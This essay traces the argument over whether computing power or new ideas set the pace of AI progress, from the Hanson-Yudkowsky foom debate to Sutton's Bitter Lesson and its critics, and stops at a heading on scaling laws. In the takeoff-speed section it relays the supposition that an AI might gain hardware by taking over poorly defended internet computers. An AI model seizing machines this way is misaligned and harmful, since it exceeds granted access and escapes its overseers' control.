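# The bitter lesson and scaling results as evidence that computing power sets the pace of AI progress

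## The earlier argument over whether hardware or ideas limit AI

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on both computing power and the quality of the methods that use it, and researchers have long disagreed over which of these holds the field back. If computing power is the limit, forecasters can estimate the pace of AI from fairly steady trends in chip prices and budgets, but those trends help little if the limit is ideas, because nobody can predict when a discovery will come. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had one of the longest arguments on the subject from 2008 to 2013, before large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting it piece by piece) became the centre of AI research.

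### Compute, price-performance and algorithms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Because one FLOP is tiny, people often count in petaFLOP, a quadrillion operations each, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026). In this argument, the size of a training run is its total compute, however long the run takes. A machine that performs one petaFLOP every second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, and ten such machines working together reach the same total in under two and a half hours.

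Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys. The research group Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The compute used to train leading language models has grown much faster, rising about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better chips account for only a small part of that rise. Developers got the rest by spending more, both to buy more chips and to run them for longer. The debaters of 2008 mostly thought about price-performance, which they called Moore's Law. Strictly, Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but they used the term loosely for any steady doubling of computing power.

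An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. Suppose a computer has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. Reading from the top may take a million comparisons. Checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating takes about twenty. Switching to the second procedure can therefore save as much time as running the first on a machine fifty thousand times as fast. In AI, "algorithm" covers the design of a system as well as the procedure for training it. Hanson and Yudkowsky usually wrote "architecture" for the general design of a mind, as opposed to "content", the particular things the mind knows.

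In the compute-paced view, AI advances mainly as fast as usable compute grows, and the needed ideas arrive along the way. In the insight-limited view, AI advances mainly when someone finds a key idea, and more compute cannot replace that idea. Both sides agree that a working system needs compute and ideas, but they disagree about which one limits progress.

### The hardware argument and its weak premise

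In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that AI machines tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He estimated the processing power and memory needed to match the brain's general intellectual performance, extended past trends in hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

Twelve years later, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg broke this kind of argument, which several well-known writers on AI had made, into steps in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010). The first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within a few decades. The second is that once it is cheap, somebody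 will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two more decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

Nearly all the doubt falls on the middle step, since someone with a fast machine still has to work out what to run on it. Summarizing the same work, Sandberg (2010) granted in *Why early singularities are softer* that better hardware had brought real gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but software improvements often seemed to bring bigger ones. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved on a similar scale. His explanation was that AI depends on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people do in ten, because each experiment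 has to finish before anyone can design the next.

The billionfold comparison is consistent with ideas being the bottleneck, but it is equally consistent with each tenfold increase in compute bringing a modest, regular gain and the machines of 2010 still being far too small. Nobody at the time had a measure of machine intelligence good enough to distinguish these possibilities. Still, the prevailing view seems to have been that ideas were the bottleneck. In an abstract on how fast AI design might proceed after the first human-level systems, Salamon (2011) described a software bottleneck as what "most current AI researchers suspect".

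### Yudkowsky's case that algorithms dominate

Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. They mainly argued about whether an AI that could improve itself might race ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, which Yudkowsky called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that also includes the transcript of a live debate from 2011 and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. The two men kept returning to whether AI was short of hardware or ideas, because the answer affects whether foom could happen.

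Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about Moravec-style forecasts, but he dropped them when he decided that the hardware a mind needs depends on how well the mind is designed, so a single figure for "human-equivalent" hardware means little. His main evidence came from biology. Chimpanzees share, by his figure, 95 percent of human DNA, and their brains have similar gross anatomy. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. These are small differences in hardware, yet only humans build rockets. Adding more hardware does not produce the same result either, since four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can. Yudkowsky concluded that "software improvements here almost certainly completely dominate hardware".

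He also argued from the timing of human evolution that the search for better brain designs had not met diminishing returns on the way to human level. Natural selection works blindly and at a roughly constant pressure, and it went from early hominids to modern humans without slowing down. He saw no reason for the returns to stop at human level.

The chimpanzee comparison was important to Yudkowsky's case, but it could not settle whether hardware or ideas matter more, because the same facts have other explanations. If human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same layout and the human brain is three times the size, size may explain the difference in ability. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and suggested that better software had made every extra bit of brain more valuable, so that evolution then settled on a larger one. He had no independent evidence for that order of events. Hanson offered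 a third explanation in 2011: humans pulled ahead because language and free hands let them pass discoveries on. Culture of this kind does little until it crosses a threshold, and then it accumulates, so the gap between the species could arise without a great difference in brain design.

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about hardware in a blog comment in December 2008. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky thought this forecast was about right on hardware but overestimated how much computing power a mind needs. He suspected that, with the right design, one could build a mind about as formidable as a human on an ordinary desktop computer of the day, or perhaps on one from 1996. Neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second, while a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, and he did not think evolution had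 found clever ways around this slowness. He called his claim "just a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it", and it should be read that way, but it shows how far he took the view that AI was limited by insight. If he was right, desktop computers had been powerful enough for human-level AI for as long as twelve years, and researchers lacked only the ideas to build it.

Yudkowsky thought extra compute helped, but how much depended on the algorithm. He used chess as an example. IBM's program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions by brute force. The strength of such a program grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they study, because they learn the regularities of the game. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI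 somewhere between the two might improve ten times as fast with ten thousand times the compute, so its speed of improvement would grow with the fourth root of compute. Even at that rate, he thought, suddenly gaining many more machines could push a slowly self-improving AI over a threshold, the way adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

By the end of 2008 Yudkowsky was calling intelligence "mostly about architecture" and architecture "mostly about deep insights". His main example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a compact way of representing what causes what and with what probability. In the 2013 report he wrote that he no longer expected Moore's Law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AI designs better AI. One reason was that "I expect returns on algorithms to dominate", and the other was that he thought an AI would spread onto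 existing computers sooner than wait for Intel to build a new generation of chips.

That sentence is about what happens after AI has begun to improve itself. It does not directly address what limits human researchers before then, though he held a similar view on that. A page later he wrote that he expected AI to be mostly a matter of algorithms, but could not rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

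### Hanson's case for cheap hardware and many small ideas

Hanson stated his side most compactly in July 2011, after a live debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. Hanson wrote that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, and he gave five reasons to believe that powerful ones are rare. The last was that AI successes mostly come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserves only small credit.

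Hanson stated the compute-paced view clearly eight years before Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* made it famous, but he gave little support for it. He pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig on mass data beating elegant theories. He did not measure how much of any success came from hardware. He also attributed most recent big successes to a better ability to combine many small contributions, which is a different cause. Cheap hardware and accumulated small ideas can both produce steady progress, so telling which did requires measuring them separately.

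Hanson's argument centred on small contributions and drew on economics. He said studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements, and that large, widely useful ones are rare. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what computers would become, and he meant to use his tools to build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds were like cities in this respect. New York works because of a mass of details that have adapted to each other, so nobody redesigns it from a single theory.

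Hanson also expected human-level machine intelligence to come first from whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. That route needs scanners, neuroscience and a great deal of compute, but very little understanding of how thought works. He guessed it would take two to six decades. In his scenario, the timing depends on cost. Hardly anyone can raise the money for an attempt with a one percent chance of success when it costs a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups try when it costs less than a billion. The winner is seldom more than a year ahead, and most later gains come from many small reductions in the cost of the simulation.

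The part of Hanson's case that has aged worst is his praise for Cyc. Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own problem-solving rules, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from this work that architecture was overrated and that programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. So he started Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a computer, statement by statement, to give the system enough knowledge to read and learn on its own. In a post titled "I Heart Cyc", Hanson called Lenat's view reasonable and admired a knowledge base of "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration".

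Yudkowsky responded by proposing to replace every English word in Cyc with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. A chess program, he argued, would play just as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but nothing would connect its other symbols to the world. He called its contents "fake knowledge", and wrote elsewhere that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action too, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good first skill to build on. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and wondered whether it had too little content or the wrong kind.

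Hanson anticipated part of the bitter lesson, but his praise for Cyc conflicts with Sutton's advice to stop building human knowledge into machines and rely on general methods that improve with more compute. Yudkowsky's instincts were better on that point, but Hanson was closer to right about old methods and cheap hardware. Hanson expected advanced AI to need a lot of compute, a lot of content and many small ideas, while Yudkowsky expected it to need a few deep ideas and little else. Neither argued in full for a third possibility, a fairly simple method that learns its content from data using an enormous amount of compute.

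### Why the answer bears on takeoff speed

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson gave less than a one percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he put Yudkowsky's estimate at over ten percent. Much of that difference comes from disagreement over whether the last thing such an AI needs is more hardware or new ideas.

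If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, as Sandberg pointed out, and there will be little spare computing power for a second copy. Running more copies, or faster ones, will require more chips, which take time and money to get and which rivals can buy too. An intelligence explosion that starts this way will at first grow only about as fast as the hardware supply.

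The missing piece might instead be an idea, and it might arrive fifteen years after adequate hardware. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, it will have doubled ten times by then, and the money that would once have bought enough hardware to run one copy of the AI will buy enough to run about a thousand. Writers on the subject call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. A single laboratory could make the discovery in an afternoon and gain the whole thousandfold increase at once. Yudkowsky thought the world already had a hardware overhang in 2008, with very fast computers that nobody knew how to use for thinking.

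Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, and pessimists a late and abrupt one. Sandberg worried most about a late takeoff, because after decades of disappointment few institutions would be ready and the leading project would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. He also thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was late and gradual.

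If the missing software consists of thousands of small ideas spread across many firms, as Hanson pictured it, it can arrive late but still gradually, with each idea leaking to competitors before the next one comes. The insight-limited view therefore leads to a sudden local jump only if the ideas are large and few. A jump could also be sudden when hardware is the limit. Yudkowsky noted that an AI might close a hardware gap in minutes by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting a great many. That works only if the world has far more machines than the AI is already using.

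### AlphaGo Zero, 2017

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, whereas earlier versions had used two, and it learned only by playing against itself. It passed human level after three days and became the strongest version up to then.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero's success supported his side of the debate against Hanson's. He said that a simpler architecture had outperformed a more complicated one. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of content that was supposed to hinder rapid gains, and played better. A single laboratory had pulled ahead without buying specialised parts from a wide market of suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs that had never come close to beating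 a professional had become far better than any human, with no self-improving AI involved. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against progress that fast.

Hanson replied within days that the news changed very little. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the simple general tools, such as list sorting and linear regression, that computer science has always produced and that beat people at particular tasks. An AI able to do most jobs in an economy, he argued, would still need a great many tools in complicated combinations, and in such systems the details matter more than the architecture. In an earlier exchange about AlphaGo, he had said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that AI innovations come in bigger and more general lumps than other software innovations. A single Go program did not provide that evidence. Hanson claimed only that the result was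 compatible with his view, while Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that it supported his own.

Yudkowsky had the stronger case on content, at least for Go, where hand-collected knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. The result gave his position less support on compute. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can keep generating its own experience for as long as someone pays for the machines. Yudkowsky himself allowed that other groups might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because Google had special AI chips that were not generally available. AlphaGo Zero's combination of a simple method and a large amount of computation fits the view that computing power sets the pace of progress. Neither man added up how much computation the self-play had taken.

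### What each view predicts

The view that hardware limits AI and the view that ideas do lead to different expectations, though few people held either in its pure form. Hanson mostly thought computing power was the limit, but he also favored hand-entered knowledge and thought progress depended on thousands of small ideas. Steady progress alone cannot show which view is right, because a steady supply of small ideas would also produce it.

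| | If compute sets the pace | If missing ideas set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Bigger budgets for chips and training keep buying better systems | Bigger budgets soon stop helping, until someone finds a better method |
| Small teams | They fall behind whoever can afford the most compute | One with the right idea can overtake far richer rivals on modest machines |
| Old ideas on new hardware | Methods that once disappointed begin to work with little change | They fail in the same ways as before, only faster |
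| Jumps in capability | Rare, and mostly after a jump in compute | Long flat stretches, then leaps that are larger the longer the hardware has been waiting |

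## What the bitter lesson essay claims and how well its examples support it

Rich Sutton of the University of Alberta is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In March 2019 he posted a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which many people have since cited as the classic statement of the compute-paced view. The essay looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power "are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton, 2019). This claim is narrower than the compute-paced view, and the essay's four cases vary considerably in how well they support it.

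### The argument in steps

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Research projects are short, so most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the problem would be about the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, researchers get far more computing power, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

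He then makes four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. Doing so always helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders progress, because it complicates the system and makes extra computing power harder to use. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead put massive computation into search or learning. Search means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and comparing where they lead. Learning means letting a program adjust itself from data or experience. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the approach that succeeds is seldom the one researchers favored.

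As a made-up example, suppose a hand-built program scores 60 on a test and gains one point for every tenfold increase in compute, while a general learning program scores 30 and gains ten. The learning program catches up once compute has grown about 2,150-fold. If the compute a researcher can afford doubles every eighteen months, that takes between sixteen and seventeen years. If someone improves the learning program so that it gains twenty points per tenfold increase, it catches up after a 38-fold increase, in about eight years. The original learning program would also catch up in about eight years if compute doubled every nine months instead. The general method wins in each case, but how soon it wins depends on the quality of the method as well as on how fast compute grows.

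### Advice, history and cause

People who cite the essay often treat three different claims as one. The first is advice that researchers should work on methods that keep improving with more compute. The second is the historical claim that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, such methods beat the ones that relied on human knowledge. The third is the causal claim that growth in compute sets the pace of AI progress.

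Sutton states both the advice and the historical claim plainly, though he covers each case in one paragraph and gives almost no figures. He only partly makes the causal claim. He calls the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" why general methods win, and writes that only making use of computation matters in the long run. This explains which methods win, but it does little to explain when they win. He does not measure a rate of progress or check whether AI advanced faster in years when hardware improved faster.

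He also mentions a second condition. Hand-built knowledge turned out to be a waste of researchers' time, he writes, once computing power was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means takes an idea. So does following his closing advice to "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" of the world, because someone has to invent the meta-methods, which are procedures for discovering things rather than stores of things already discovered. Sutton disagrees with his colleagues about what kind of idea to look for.

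Someone who thinks AI progress depends on new insights can agree with nearly all of this. Yudkowsky, who held that view, counted AlphaGo Zero as support for his side. Sutton's essay supports the view that compute sets the pace of AI progress only if methods for using the compute appear soon after it does, or were available all along. His four cases offer a rough test of this premise. Compute was probably the bottleneck if the winning ideas were decades old and began to work on new machines, but probably not if the ideas were new.

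### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in May 1997, ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. Its basic method dated from the 1950s, when programmers already knew how to make a computer look several moves ahead and skip lines of play that could not affect its choice. Sutton is therefore right that much of the achievement came from running an old kind of search on very fast hardware.

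Sutton is less convincing when he presents Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as a defeat for human chess knowledge. In his notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak but judged them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. For example, a pawn normally blocks the rook behind it, but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have had with nothing in the way. Its builders thought this rule was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. They had worked out many other features by having experts study games that earlier versions had lost.

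Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and knowledge, and that seems right. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess by playing itself, with no hand-built features, so Sutton's claim about the long run holds up. But Nielsen guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten any system built in 1997 using AlphaZero's approach. If so, the chess programmers of the 1990s were right to build their knowledge of the game into their programs.

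Computers took almost twenty years longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Against Lee, DeepMind used 48 of Google's own AI chips.

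AlphaGo combined older ideas with newer ones. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether such successes had felt like new breakthroughs. Sutton pointed to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that also learned by playing itself, and said that in some sense AlphaGo was "merely a scaling up of that process". He added that it was quite a lot of scaling up, and that AlphaGo also had an innovation in how it searched.

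Sutton notes the twenty-year delay between chess and Go but does not say how much of it was a wait for hardware. At least some of it was a wait for a better search method. Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring a position, so the search that worked in chess worked badly in Go. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Researchers introduced it in 2006, so a programmer in 1995 with the hardware of 2016 would have known about self-play but not about this kind of search.

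AlphaGo also began by learning from about 30 million positions in games between people. DeepMind did not show that it could do without human games until 2017, with AlphaGo Zero.

### Speech recognition

Sutton's evidence is thinnest for speech recognition. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition between speech recognition systems in the 1970s. Some teams built in knowledge of words, individual speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. Sutton writes that these newer methods did much more computation and won. A set of slides by Rogers (2026) repeats a joke that reflects the same doubt about built-in knowledge, in which a speech recogniser improved every time its maker fired a linguist.

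Mathematicians worked out hidden Markov models in the second half of the 1960s, and speech researchers took them up within about ten years, using computers that were very weak by later standards. The success of such a recent idea on weak machines fits the view that insight limits progress at least as well as the view that computing power sets the pace. Sutton's summary also simplifies the history. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met DARPA's targets in 1976 by searching a large network into which its builders had compiled their knowledge of words and grammar.

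Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later replaced hidden Markov models in speech recognition. This change is better evidence that computing power drives progress, since neural networks had been around for decades. But both methods learn from recordings, so it is hardly a case of computation beating human knowledge.

### Computer vision and AlexNet

Vision is the best of the four cases for the view that ideas succeed only once hardware is powerful enough. Early researchers told their programs what to look for in an image, such as edges or simple solid shapes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet. For 15.3 percent of the photographs, the correct label was not among AlexNet's five best guesses.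 Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, put its lead over earlier models at more than ten percentage points. The Toronto group trained it in five to six days on two gaming GPUs.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces this design to 1982. She dates its combination with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors, to 1989, 23 years before AlexNet. Hooker attributes the delay largely to hardware. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel and handles instructions one after another, while a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications that GPUs can do in parallel.

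Even AlexNet's success did not come from compute alone. Its builders used a simpler type of artificial neuron that trained faster, and a recent technique called dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples. They also had more than a million hand-labelled training photographs. Like the GPUs, these labels didn't exist in 1989.

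### Brooks on hidden human work

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had moved their knowledge elsewhere rather than taken it out of AI systems. The designers of a convolutional network build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and making the network learn this would multiply the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and label the data. Brooks described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. He argued that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach a network this is just another way of building the knowledge in.

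Sutton had already conceded part of this, since he wrote that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. A defender of his essay can also argue that designing a general learning architecture once, for thousands of uses, is different from writing rules about stop signs. And some of the built-in structure has proved unnecessary. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which assumes much less about images than a convolutional network does. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on a modest number of pictures, but better when trained on hundreds of millions.

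Brooks also worried that Moore's Law was slowing so much that relying on ever more computation would make AI impractical, and that the price of training would shut out university departments. The worry about universities was reasonable, but the worry about impracticality has held up poorly, because the price-performance of AI chips has kept improving fast, by Epoch AI's estimate, and developers have also increased their spending.

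Brooks is right on his central point that every success so far has taken "substantial amounts of human ingenuity", so compute alone was not sufficient. But he does not show that this ingenuity, though necessary, was in short supply. If plenty of capable people are ready to design networks and collect data as soon as the machines are fast enough, compute can still set the pace.

### The choice of cases

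Sutton picked four cases in which general methods had won. A proper test would start from a list of problems chosen without looking at the results. It would include problems where built-in knowledge still wins, and general methods that improved little when researchers gave them more compute. Sutton does not attempt such a test, and his essay mentions no failed attempts at scaling.

Nielsen supplies some of the cases the essay leaves out. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring large whole numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than Moore's Law. Nielsen thinks it is cheating to dismiss these as not being AI problems, because people tend to reserve the name "AI" for problems that explicit human understanding has trouble with. He has a point, although someone who only wants to know what limits AI can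 reasonably leave these cases out.

Some of his other cases come from science. In lattice field theory, a way of doing particle physics calculations on a grid, ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. That limit seems sensible. The lesson would then cover tasks such as recognising a face or judging a Go position, which people can do without being able to explain how.

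Nielsen also objects to the word "ultimately". Sutton does not say whether the long run is five years or a hundred. If a hybrid system wins today, he can answer that a more general one will replace it eventually. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to build this decade, and it makes the historical claim very hard to refute.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, who wrote her essay while working at Google, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out in this way for decades. Several groups built unusual computers for AI in the 1980s, but most of these suited programs that manipulate logical statements, as did the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog. Then the video game industry paid for the development of GPUs,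 and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks.

She illustrates how much the type of chip matters with two experiments. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. The general fall in the price of computation over one year can explain very little of that difference.

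Hooker's history partly supports the view that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, because it includes good ideas that went unused until suitable hardware appeared. It also complicates that view, because adding up FLOP treats all computation as interchangeable, while a network benefits little from computation it cannot use efficiently. Chipmakers now design their products around the multiplications that neural networks rely on, so a new idea that needs other operations starts at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to help a program recognise objects from different angles, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Some methods that appear to scale may do so because the industry has built its hardware to fit them.

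It is hard to say how much this matters, because capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Hooker admits that nobody can easily find out how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that her new company, Adaption Labs, is trying to build AI systems that use less computing power.

### Twenty years of vision papers

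Yousefi and Collins made the most systematic attempt to check Sutton's history. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models read each paper's title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how far the work relied on learning rather than hand-engineering and how well the method would scale with more computation. The researchers then compared each paper's total score with its citation count.

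The scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but the scores for using search in place of hand-made rules did not. From 2016 to 2021, papers with higher search scores tended to get fewer citations than papers with lower search scores that were rated the same on everything else. Sutton recommends two general methods, learning and search, so the trend in computer vision supports only his advice about learning.

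Yousefi and Collins conclude that the lesson has become increasingly important in the field, but their citation figures don't show a steady rise. Before 2015, a paper's total mark explained at most 5 percent of the variation in citations among papers from the same year. The share jumped to 17 percent in 2015, stayed near 13 percent for the next two years, fell to almost nothing in 2021, and recovered to 9 percent in 2024. The effect per point was largest in 2017, when one extra point out of fifty was associated with about 20 percent more citations. These figures seem to reflect deep learning taking over the field, with the largest citation gains going to those who switched early.

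The method also has weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that no human expert checked the marks. The language models' training data probably included the famous papers, so the models may have marked them with hindsight. More importantly, citations show what other researchers found useful or fashionable, and counting them cannot separate the contribution of faster chips from that of better networks or larger sets of labelled photographs. The results support Sutton's claim about which methods spread, at least in vision, but neither strengthen nor weaken the causal claim.

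### Sutton on large language models

Many people regard large language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, but Sutton has doubts. *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (Buchanan, 2026), for instance, lists language processing next to AlphaZero as evidence that Sutton was right about scaling. When Patel raised the matter in 2025, Sutton called it "an interesting question". He said that language models clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models once the supply of such text runs short, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

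Patel answered that developers were already training language models by trial and error on hard mathematics problems, and asked why that could not extend to other subjects. Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning, since a program can work out the consequences of its own steps, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He granted that one could start from human knowledge and add a scalable method afterwards, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into the first approach. Patel was not persuaded, and argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation learning and reinforcement learning complement each other. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

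Anna Rogers agrees with Sutton that the text matters, but concludes that scaling up language models has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. Her ICLR Blogposts article *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that a Go program can generate as many equally reliable games as it likes, while somebody has to write every good text. Sutton hopes to escape the dependence on human knowledge, but Rogers thinks it is unavoidable wherever people want a system to model that knowledge.

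Sutton's objection to language models is hard to reconcile with his essay. In 2019 he counted deep learning for speech as a success for the lesson and praised its "learning on huge training sets". People had spoken and transcribed those recordings, just as people had labelled the photographs for AlexNet. If learning from human data disqualifies language models, it also disqualifies the modern successes in speech and vision, leaving only chess and Go. Deep Blue used thousands of chess features and the first AlphaGo studied human games, so only later programs for those games would qualify. The essay makes better sense if "human knowledge" means what researchers write into the program by hand. By that definition, language models are a fair example of the lesson.

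His more recent statements go further. The research institute Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises a talk in which he argued that AI had largely "lost its way" as it became a huge industry. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from experience. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas". The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. That same month, according to 金's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), he told reporters in Shanghai that the past eight years had somewhat disappointed him because the industry had concentrated on human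 data and neglected what AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown about learning from experience.

Sutton still stands by the lesson. He restated it in a talk in Shanghai on the same day, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026). A method that learns more from each watt should also learn more from a whole data centre, so a 20-watt agent is compatible with his 2019 advice. His present position is much harder to reconcile with the view that compute sets the pace, because he thought the field was short of ideas in 2026, when AI companies had vastly more computing power than in 2019.

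Sutton's opinion does not settle whether language models support the compute-paced view. They could be excellent evidence for it even if he wishes people had built something else. His authority cannot establish the view either, since he told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one period of 70 years and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". Language models can count as a success for the lesson or as the next method it predicts will be overtaken, depending on whether their training text is treated as raw data or as built-in human knowledge. Using them as evidence about the pace of AI requires measurements of how much they improve as compute grows, and Sutton's essay has none.

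## How scaling laws tie a model's error to compute, and what they hold fixed

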